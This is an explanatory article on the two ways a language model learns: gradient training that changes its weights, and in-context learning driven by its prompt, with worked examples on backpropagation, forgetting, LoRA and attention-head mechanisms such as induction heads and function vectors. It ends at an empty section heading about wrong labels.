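# Gradient training and in-context learning: two ways a language model learns

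## Weights, activations and the two ways a model's behaviour can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It can write whole documents by repeating this step. Two sets of numbers determine its output. The weights, or parameters, define the model and stay the same from one input to the next unless something changes them. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from a particular input and discards when it is done with that input.

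Changing either a model's weights or its activations changes its behaviour. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps that reduce a measured error. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The model does better at a task because of information in its input, which affects its behaviour only through the activations.

### One fact taught twice

Suppose a company hires a new office manager, Ilse Varga, and wants its chatbot to give her name when someone asks who holds the job. Its engineers could fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on a small set of sentences about Varga. Each training step slightly changes many of the model's weights to make those sentences more probable. The engineers can then discard the sentences, because the changed weights lead the model to give Varga's name to every user until later training disturbs them.

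Alternatively, the engineers could write "The office manager is Ilse Varga" at the top of the prompt, the text that the model receives before it produces an answer. When the model processes this sentence, it computes activations that steer the answer towards the right name. The weights stay the same, so the model goes back to its old behaviour in any conversation that starts without the sentence.

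Let θ be the weights, x the question and f the fact. The original model's answer probabilities are P(answer | x; θ). Fine-tuning changes the weights to θ′, which gives P(answer | x; θ′). Prompting adds f to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, which gives P(answer | f, x; θ). *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) sorts the usual methods of giving a model new information into the same two families, parameter-based and context-based.

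O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The fine-tuned version had to answer questions about Zorvathine without the fact in its prompt, so any correct answer had to come from the weights. They also gave the original model the same questions with the fact written in front. It got 4% of the questions right without the fact and 91% with it, under a lenient grading that accepts any answer containing the relevant information.

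O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty facts, one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen under stricter grading. Accuracy was 1% when the training had repeated each fact in two fixed wordings, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples per fact. All the facts share one set of weights, so training on a later fact can impair the model's use of earlier ones, whereas a sentence in a prompt affects only its own conversation.

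### What happens inside the model

A model operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. For each position in a text, the model computes the probability of every token in the vocabulary given the preceding tokens, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). For example, after "To be or not to", a model might give "be" the highest probability (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To generate text, the system chooses a probable token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

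The network that computes these probabilities consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes at two bytes each. The units' outputs for a particular input are called activations. At every layer, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, with 6,144 entries in this model. The vector starts out the same for a given token wherever it occurs, and reflects more of its context from layer to layer. A forward pass is one run from the input through all the layers (61 in this model) to the probabilities for the next token.

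Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for language models. A transformer layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's, while the feed-forward layer "processes just one token" (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). In the Varga example, attention can bring the name from the top of the prompt to where it is needed for the answer.

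Attention works with three further vectors, which the layer computes from each token's own. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes them by their roles: the query represents the information that is relevant to a token, the key represents what the token has to offer, and the value is the content it can pass on. For the token at position t, the layer compares its query qₜ with the key kᵢ of every token up to that point and mixes their values vᵢ accordingly:

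aₜᵢ = softmax(qₜ · kᵢ / √d), and output = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the proportions at "it" can favour "class". A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel. Researchers often call the proportions aₜᵢ "attention weights", but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each input. The actual weights are the fixed matrices that turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value.

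The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own response as part of it. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's current Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to the company's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

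Each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing them at every step would waste a great deal of work, so the software keeps them in a store called the key-value cache, and the cache grows with the text. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which at two bytes per number comes to 327,680 bytes for every token. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 42 gigabytes and a text of a million tokens 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes of the weights themselves. The formula gives about 250,000 bytes per token for the largest K2-Horizon model, or roughly 130 gigabytes for the longest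 context that its developers trained it on.

So the temporary part of a model's state can be larger than the permanent part, but it is still temporary. Anthropic lets customers who reuse the opening of a prompt keep its cache between requests. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a lifetime of five minutes by default, renewed at each use, or an hour at extra cost. The company then deletes the cache, but running the text through the same weights again will produce a new set of keys and values.

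### From pretraining to use

Developers produce the weights in stages. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual sequence as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then a stage, often reinforcement learning, that adapts the model to human preferences. The stages differ mainly in the quantity each one increases.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, raises Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token, summed over a huge body of text. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a good response y, and raises Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is almost the same formula except that only the response tokens count. In reinforcement learning, the model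 produces its own attempts instead of imitating a given response, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. All of these stages update the weights using gradients, which are computed by backpropagation. Researchers use the term in-weights learning for what the model learns through these updates.

Actual training is more complicated than the textbook sequence. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. A second stage, mid-training, kept the same objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully. During this stage, the team also lengthened the context window from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a separate version for each of five domains,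 such as search and scientific reasoning, and combined the five sets of weights into one model, a merger that takes a few minutes. Finally, it used supervised fine-tuning to repair weaknesses that appeared after the merger. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now generally include a mid-training stage, though developers have published little about how they build it.

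Inference, the use of the model to produce output, begins after training ends, and the weights normally no longer change. As a result, according to *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026), whatever a user supplies at run time goes into the prompt, the model processes it again on every request, and the system discards it when the request ends. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its model Claude Fable 5.2. If Ilse Varga took up her post in October 2026, that model can produce her name only if its context contains it.

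A chatbot can seem to remember its users from one week to the next without any change to its weights. In Anthropic's products, the model writes a note during one conversation, which is stored outside the weights, and the software inserts it into the context of the next. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application has the model summarise it and replaces the original text with the summary, which can lose details. Fixed weights are the normal arrangement, but there are exceptions. Hernández-Lobato proposes a second network that generates some of a model's weights from live data, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) concerns models that edit their own parameters.

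### Where the name "in-context learning" comes from

The term "in-context learning" goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. At the time, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for a particular job on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues wanted to remove that requirement, so they put the task in the prompt, as an instruction with no examples ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), or with as many as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). OpenAI had tried the same approach earlier with GPT-2, but the results were weak, such as 4% on the factual questions in Natural Questions.

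GPT-3 was far larger, with 175 billion weights, and did much better. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. In another test, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, and more steeply in larger models. The results resembled learning curves, but Brown and colleagues pointed out that they involved no gradient updates.

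They explained the result as meta-learning, in which training on many tasks teaches a system to pick up new ones quickly. They described two loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which changes the weights and gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop, which they named in-context learning, runs inside the forward pass, where the model uses those skills to adapt to the current task. Later researchers apply the name to more than worked examples. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that answers questions about whole sets of documents in its context.

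### The questions that follow

In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch at inference or only recognises a pattern from training. In an interview quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, the researcher Sewon Min said that if learning means gaining an ability the system did not have before, then it requires gradient updates, and whatever happens at inference is a consequence of learning in pretraining. How much a model with fixed weights can acquire from its context is partly a question for experiment and partly a question of what counts as an ability.

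It is also unclear why in-context learning exists at all. Pretraining only optimises next-token prediction, so some feature of the data or the training must turn that into an ability to pick up new tasks from a prompt. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) called the mechanisms "still largely unknown". They show that a forward pass with context is mathematically equivalent to one without the context but with slightly different feed-forward weights. Such results have led some researchers to suspect that in-context learning and gradient training are fundamentally the same process, and that a model carries out something like gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used in training, without changing its actual weights.

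Gradient training and in-context learning can lead a model to different conclusions from the same evidence. Lampinen and colleagues gave models identical invented information by both routes and found that the models often generalised more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning. The two kinds of learning have different inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The reasons for this difference matter when deciding whether to put information in a model's weights or its context. They also matter for continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after a model has gone into use, because neither a temporary context nor fixed weights can provide it alone.

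Descriptions of how language models learn borrow heavily from human psychology. Anthropic calls the context window a "working memory" and the knowledge in the weights "parametric memory", and other writers compare pretraining with evolution. These comparisons imply claims about what lasts, what fades and what can move from one store to the other, and we can check those claims against how weights and activations work.

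## How backpropagated gradients change a model

In gradient training, the model makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error. The training software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats.

### Loss, gradient and update

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, which at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

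L = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". Training averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, the set of texts the model processes between updates.

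The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight w. The entry, written ∂L/∂w, is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises and the others stay fixed. A positive entry means that lowering the weight would reduce the loss, so the update goes against the gradient:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

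Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient in one backward pass. Estimating the gradient by nudging one weight at a time and running the model again would take 379 billion extra forward passes per update for a model with 379 billion weights. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus. If a weight changes a unit's output at one rate, and that output changes the loss at another, then the weight changes the loss at the product of the two rates. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the method for networks with hidden layers in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, and noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently discovered variants of it.

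### A worked example

Suppose a network has two layers, with one unit in each and no function applied to the sums. The input x times the first weight w₁ gives a hidden value h, and h times the second weight w₂ gives the output y. Let x = 1, both weights be 0.5, and the target be 1. Because the output isn't a probability, the loss here is half the squared error, as in the 1986 paper.

The forward pass gives:

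- h = w₁x = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- y = w₂h = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- L = ½(y − 1)² = ½ × (−0.75)² ≈ 0.281

The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input:

- ∂L/∂y = y − 1 = −0.75
- ∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y × h = −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375
- ∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y × w₂ = −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375
- ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × x = −0.375 × 1 = −0.375

With a learning rate of 0.4, each weight becomes 0.5 − 0.4 × (−0.375) = 0.65. The output rises from 0.25 to 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, and the loss falls to about 0.167.

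Each weight's gradient is the activation that entered it times the error signal from the layer above, so the software has to keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The first weight's gradient also depends on the second weight, because w₁ affects the output only through w₂. In a deeper network, the same two multiplications repeat at each layer, and where a unit feeds several others, the algorithm adds the error signals that return from them.

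Three more steps at the same learning rate bring the output to 0.95. A learning rate of 4 would have sent both weights to 2 and the output to 4, further from the target than at the start. The gradient describes only what happens near the current weights, so training takes small steps.

In a language model, the backward pass begins at the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token. In the "So long" example, this gives −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the alternatives. The update raises the score of "all" and lowers the scores of all other tokens.

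### Targets and rewards

Learning is supervised when each training input comes with a target, the output the model should have produced, and the loss compares the model's output with that target. Fine-tuning on labelled answers is supervised in this sense, with the tokens of the answer as the targets. Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss, but the next token of the text serves as the target, so nobody has to write one. Jurafsky and Martin call this self-supervised. In both cases the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones, so a text of 8,000 tokens supplies nearly 8,000 targets at once.

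Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a reward, which is a score for each of the model's attempts at a problem. The reward measures how good the attempt was but does not supply the tokens of a better one. The chain rule also cannot carry gradients back through a person's judgement or a program that checks answers. The backward pass therefore starts from the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, each multiplied by the attempt's advantage, which in a common version is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If one attempt in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The update makes every token of the successful attempt more probable, including those in any useless steps.

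A reward carries far less information than a target. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit per attempt, whereas supervised learning provides an amount proportional to the number of tokens. For attempts thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning therefore provides about a thousand times less information per token. By this estimate, the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero provided about 5.3 million bits. This is a rough argument about capacity, and a few bits can still change behaviour a great deal if they select among skills the model already has.

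### Why learning from single examples is slow

As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. To make a change that lasts across conversations, a developer has to collect the data, run the backward pass and release the new weights.

Gradient training takes repetition. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, and it needed 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. Large language models learn a fact from far fewer exposures, but the learning still builds up across them.

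Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) observed this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose intermediate versions were public, and added invented passages to the data, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each exposure, the log-probability of the facts rose sharply, then fell as training continued on other text. The decline followed a power law, steep at first and then slower. Identical repeats produced larger increases than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level.

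A fact therefore has to recur before the gain from its last appearance has worn off, which would explain why models are poor at facts that few documents mention. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that, across six intermediate versions of OLMo, the probability of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, more pretraining did not increase the gain from each exposure, as a version trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one trained on 170 billion. However, a model with 7 billion weights gained more than one with 1 billion.

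Repetition can even make up for a model's smaller size. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trains language models to produce the address of a web page in response to a search query. A model with 0.6 billion weights, trained on each pair of query and address 16 times, ranked the right address first for 67.4% of the pairs, against 64.3% for a model with 14 billion weights trained on each pair twice. Repeating the same pairs did not help with new queries for the same pages, but spreading the extra exposures over different queries did. This is an example of how narrowly a fine-tuned fact can generalise.

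### Catastrophic forgetting

Every update changes weights that also store what the model learned earlier. Suppose the network in the worked example has learned to output 1 when x is 1, and then trains on a second case, x = 2 with target 1. Gradient updates lower the product of the two weights to 0.5, so the output for the first case also falls to 0.5. That network is too small to fit both cases. A large model can often fit both old and new examples, but it can still forget the old ones because the loss includes only the examples in the current batch. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

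The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes old data with the new so that the gradient reflects both. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) notes that people who fine-tune someone else's model can rarely do this, since most developers keep some or all of their pretraining data private. The paper adjusts the learning rate instead. With a constant rate, its theoretical limit on the damage from each step allows the most damage while the loss is high, typically at the start of fine-tuning, so smaller steps protect most then.

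A model's weights can still hold information about a fact that the model seems to have forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues trained facts into a model one after another by repeating fixed statements. In the 54 cases where the model later failed every question about a fact, the fact's own sentence kept a median of 69% of its original rise in log-probability. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites similar results from other networks, where interference was strongest in the layers nearest the output and retraining those layers recovered the earlier tasks fairly easily.

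*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces the damage to a more specific place: the output embeddings, which are the vectors that convert the model's final activations into a score for each token. Forgetting concentrated in the vectors of tokens that rarely occurred in the new data. The usual training algorithm, Adam, helps to explain how weights with so little to learn can move so far. It replaces the plain gradient with

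change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v a running average of its square and ε a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives a weight with very small gradients steps nearly as large as any other's. Raising ε for the output embeddings alone shrinks those steps, and it removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, without harming the new learning. Editing the drifted vectors after training recovered less than 5%.

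Opinions differ on how serious forgetting is in current models. Transformer calls it as inevitable in large language models as it was in the toy networks of 35 years ago. That is hard to square with the measurements of Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared almost 30 models before and after a stage of further training, on 12 public benchmarks, and counted the individual questions that went from right to wrong, because an average can hide a lost fact behind a newly learned one. Lucky guesses create false losses: two random guessers on yes-or-no questions would appear to show 25% forgetting. So they subtracted the share expected by chance:

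forgetting = F − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Here F is the share of questions that flipped from right to wrong, a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of answer options. Negative results count as zero. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate but spiked on questions about culture and factual knowledge, and larger models generally forgot less. Some of the measured forgetting came from difficulty extracting the answer. For example, a model specialised in code might answer a question about a US president and then continue into a block of code.

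Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap between these results and the near-total forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues could produce. Commercial pipelines train models on large, varied datasets, whereas a model that learned from its daily experience would take in narrow pieces of data one at a time. O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect of later data by training a model on one fact and then on ten more. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts were presented as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they were presented as varied examples. The way the first fact was trained made no clear difference.

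### Low-rank adaptation

Developers often fine-tune a model without altering its original weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft, the software freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it. For an input x to that part of the network, the output becomes

W₀x + BAx

where A reduces x to a short list of r numbers and B expands that list to full length. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, against 16.8 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The error signal still travels back through the frozen weights, but only A and B receive updates. Afterwards engineers can add BA into W₀, so that the model runs no slower, or keep it apart and swap it for another.

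Adam stores m and v for every weight it trains, so training fewer weights takes less memory. For GPT-3, switching to LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The trained add-on was 35 megabytes, so a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues found that on harder material, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. They trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The fully fine-tuned model scored 26.3% on a programming test, and the best LoRA version scored 22.4%. On general tests of common sense and school science, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and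 the LoRA version 61.7%. When trained on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, a LoRA of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test.

Dataset size seems to explain most of this disagreement. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it is applied to all the layers, but falls behind when the dataset contains more information than the add-on can hold. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. This fits the company's estimate that the rewards in one training run supplied only about 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 add-on to an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million numbers to store them in.

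Training fewer numbers does not guarantee less forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both do equally well on the new task, but that some choices of learning rate and scaling make it forget more. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for their main sequence of twenty facts, merging each add-on into the model before training the next. In a variant, they kept the add-ons separate and pushed each one to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. The overlap between add-ons fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the constraint.

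## How a model learns from its context while its weights stay fixed

In-context learning is an improvement in a model's predictions that comes from information in its input, with the same weights before and after. In the typical case, the input contains k worked examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x. The model then computes

P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ)

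instead of P(y | x; θ). As in the Varga example, only the input differs. The model has learned something if the examples raise the probability of the right answer.

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, it means learning a task from worked examples in the prompt, as in Brown and colleagues' few-shot prompts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) use the broad sense in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where it means any fall in the loss as the context gets longer. They measure it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that predicts the 500th token better has used the text before it, whether that text contains examples, an instruction or just the name of a character. The prompt that names Ilse Varga as office manager produces in-context learning only in the broad sense.

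### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, studied a circuit that continues repeated patterns. (A circuit is a group of components in a network that together carry out one operation.) If token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the circuit makes B more probable. It needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a prompt contains "Ilse Varga", with each name as a single token, and later "Ilse" again:

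1. At "Varga", a head in the earlier layer attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the vector for "Varga". The vector now records that this token is "Varga" and that "Ilse" preceded it.
2. At the second "Ilse", a head in the later layer computes a query that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "Ilse". The key at "Varga" fits, because of the information copied in step 1.
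3. The later head copies the value from that position, which identifies the token as "Varga", and so raises the score of "Varga" as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. A model with a single attention layer cannot form this circuit, because each key is computed from a single token and carries no information about that token's neighbours.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that it completes "ab … a" with "b" and "uv … u" with "v", and that a model with this mechanism can handle tokens that did not appear in its training data. The model can use new information while its weights stay fixed because the weights hold a general procedure for copying tokens from the context.

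Exact copying can't explain how a model translates or classifies from examples. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar heads also complete patterns approximately, so an earlier pair resembling A and B leads them to predict B after A. They argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they switched off a head and measured the effect. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Induction heads formed at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improved.

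### Function vectors

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues independently found another mechanism, in which a model condenses the task shown in its examples into a vector. Researchers can extract this vector and add it to the model's activations on a different prompt, and the model then performs the task without useful examples. Hendel's group called these task vectors, and Todd's group called them function vectors.

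Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the extraction procedure. Suppose the task is to name the opposite of a word:

1. Run the model on many prompts, each with ten correct pairs such as "hot, cold" and then a new word. Average each attention head's output over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show opposites.
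3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.
4. Add together the average outputs of the highest-scoring 2% of heads. The sum is the function vector for "opposite".

Yin and Steinhardt added such vectors to the activations about a third of the way through the layers while the models processed shuffled examples. In most of their 12 models, this recovered most of the accuracy that correct examples would have given. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the larger models, the vector has only 4,096 numbers. That is enough because the vector only selects the task, and the knowledge that "cold" is the opposite of "hot" is already in the weights.

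Yin and Steinhardt also compared the two mechanisms in models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads were mostly different, but heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated, so earlier experiments that removed induction heads had also removed some of the function-vector mechanism. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly.

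Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the loss at token 500 with the loss at token 50, gave the opposite result. Induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement about which heads drive in-context learning therefore came from using the term in two senses. The mechanisms may also overlap. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which contribute to in-context learning of abstract relations and whose outputs can be regarded as function vectors.

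### From labelled examples to an answer

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced the whole path from examples to answer in three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Their prompts paired short sentences with meaningless labels. For instance, a complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter was labeled "bar", and a sentence about a lovely evening with friends was labeled "foo". The models could not have learned from pretraining which label went with which kind of sentence, so they had to learn it from the prompt.

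In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, into the vector of the label that follows it. Each label's key then reflects the class of its sentence, while its value identifies the label. At the end of the prompt, two heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare that class with the keys and copy the values of the matching labels. Later layers convert the result into scores for the next token. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as, in effect, induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. This mechanism supports Olsson and colleagues' idea of approximate pattern completion, and none of its steps resembles a gradient update.

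Gao and Gao tested each step by moving activations between two nearly identical prompts. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the right answer reversed. Moving only the labels' values, in layers 21 to 29, produced 86% of the swap's effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept its label, most of the effect came through the keys.

The circuit also includes heads in the early layers that detect whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the matching heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. With one example per label, the model found the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60% to 80% for two examples per label and 96% for six. Two dozen other heads lower the score of the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the model's average margin in favour of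 the right answer, but left it biased towards whichever label came last.

The share of a head's attention that goes to matching labels follows from the softmax formula:

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S)

Here N is the number of labelled examples, and n is the number whose class matches the new sentence. L is the score of a matching label when a non-matching one scores zero. S is the score of the prompt's first token, and R is the contribution of all other tokens. With constants fitted to each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads on prompts with twelve examples, but it predicted too much attention on prompts with eighteen examples. One head gave matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, so the extra examples mostly divided up a fixed amount of attention. The account covers only short sentences,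 two labels and up to twelve examples, and it may not extend to tasks such as following a long instruction.

### Where the learned state is stored

When Gao and Gao transplanted the keys and values of the label tokens at every layer, the model behaved exactly as if the labels had changed. This must be true of any transformer, because later tokens receive information about earlier ones only through the earlier tokens' keys and values. The key-value cache therefore holds what the model has learned from its examples.

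The mapping disappears when the software deletes the cache or removes the examples to make room for newer text, unless the remaining text still shows the pattern. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to a loss of long-term memory. A user can restore the mapping by supplying the examples again. For a simple task, the software can instead add a stored function vector, but it must do so on every run.

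A model can learn in context without a key-value cache. Mamba models, an alternative to transformers, compress earlier text into a state of fixed size, which is as temporary as the cache. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that a Mamba model and a hybrid with attention layers could also learn unfamiliar associations from examples.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

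A prompt with examples can improve a model's answers even if the model learns nothing new from them. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) uses a distinction between task recognition and task learning that Pan and colleagues drew in 2023. In task recognition, the model identifies the possible answers from the examples, such as "positive" and "negative", without using how the examples pair inputs with labels. It can then choose between those answers using what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model learns the mapping from inputs to labels from the examples. Task recognition is enough to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", but labelling them "foo" or "bar" requires task learning.

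Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads that specialise in recognition or in learning. A recognition head moves the model's activations towards the candidate labels as a group and away from the rest of the vocabulary. A learning head moves them towards the correct label and away from its competitors. Largely different heads did the two jobs. Induction heads mostly served recognition. The top 10% of them ranked, on average, around the top 20% of heads for recognition but only around the middle for learning. Gao and Gao's matching heads do select the correct label. This need not contradict Yang and colleagues' finding, because the standard test for induction heads uses exactly repeated tokens and can miss heads that match on the class of a sentence.

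In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this difference in two-layer transformers, which are small enough to analyse completely. They trained the transformers on sequences from random processes with ten states, in which each state depends only on the one before. A network trained on few processes learned to identify which one had produced a sequence, and then predicted the next state using transition probabilities stored in its weights. A network trained on many processes learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself with an induction head, so it could also predict sequences from processes it had never seen. The networks used different circuits for the two strategies. Identification needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but it fails on a new process.

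### What happens when the labels are wrong

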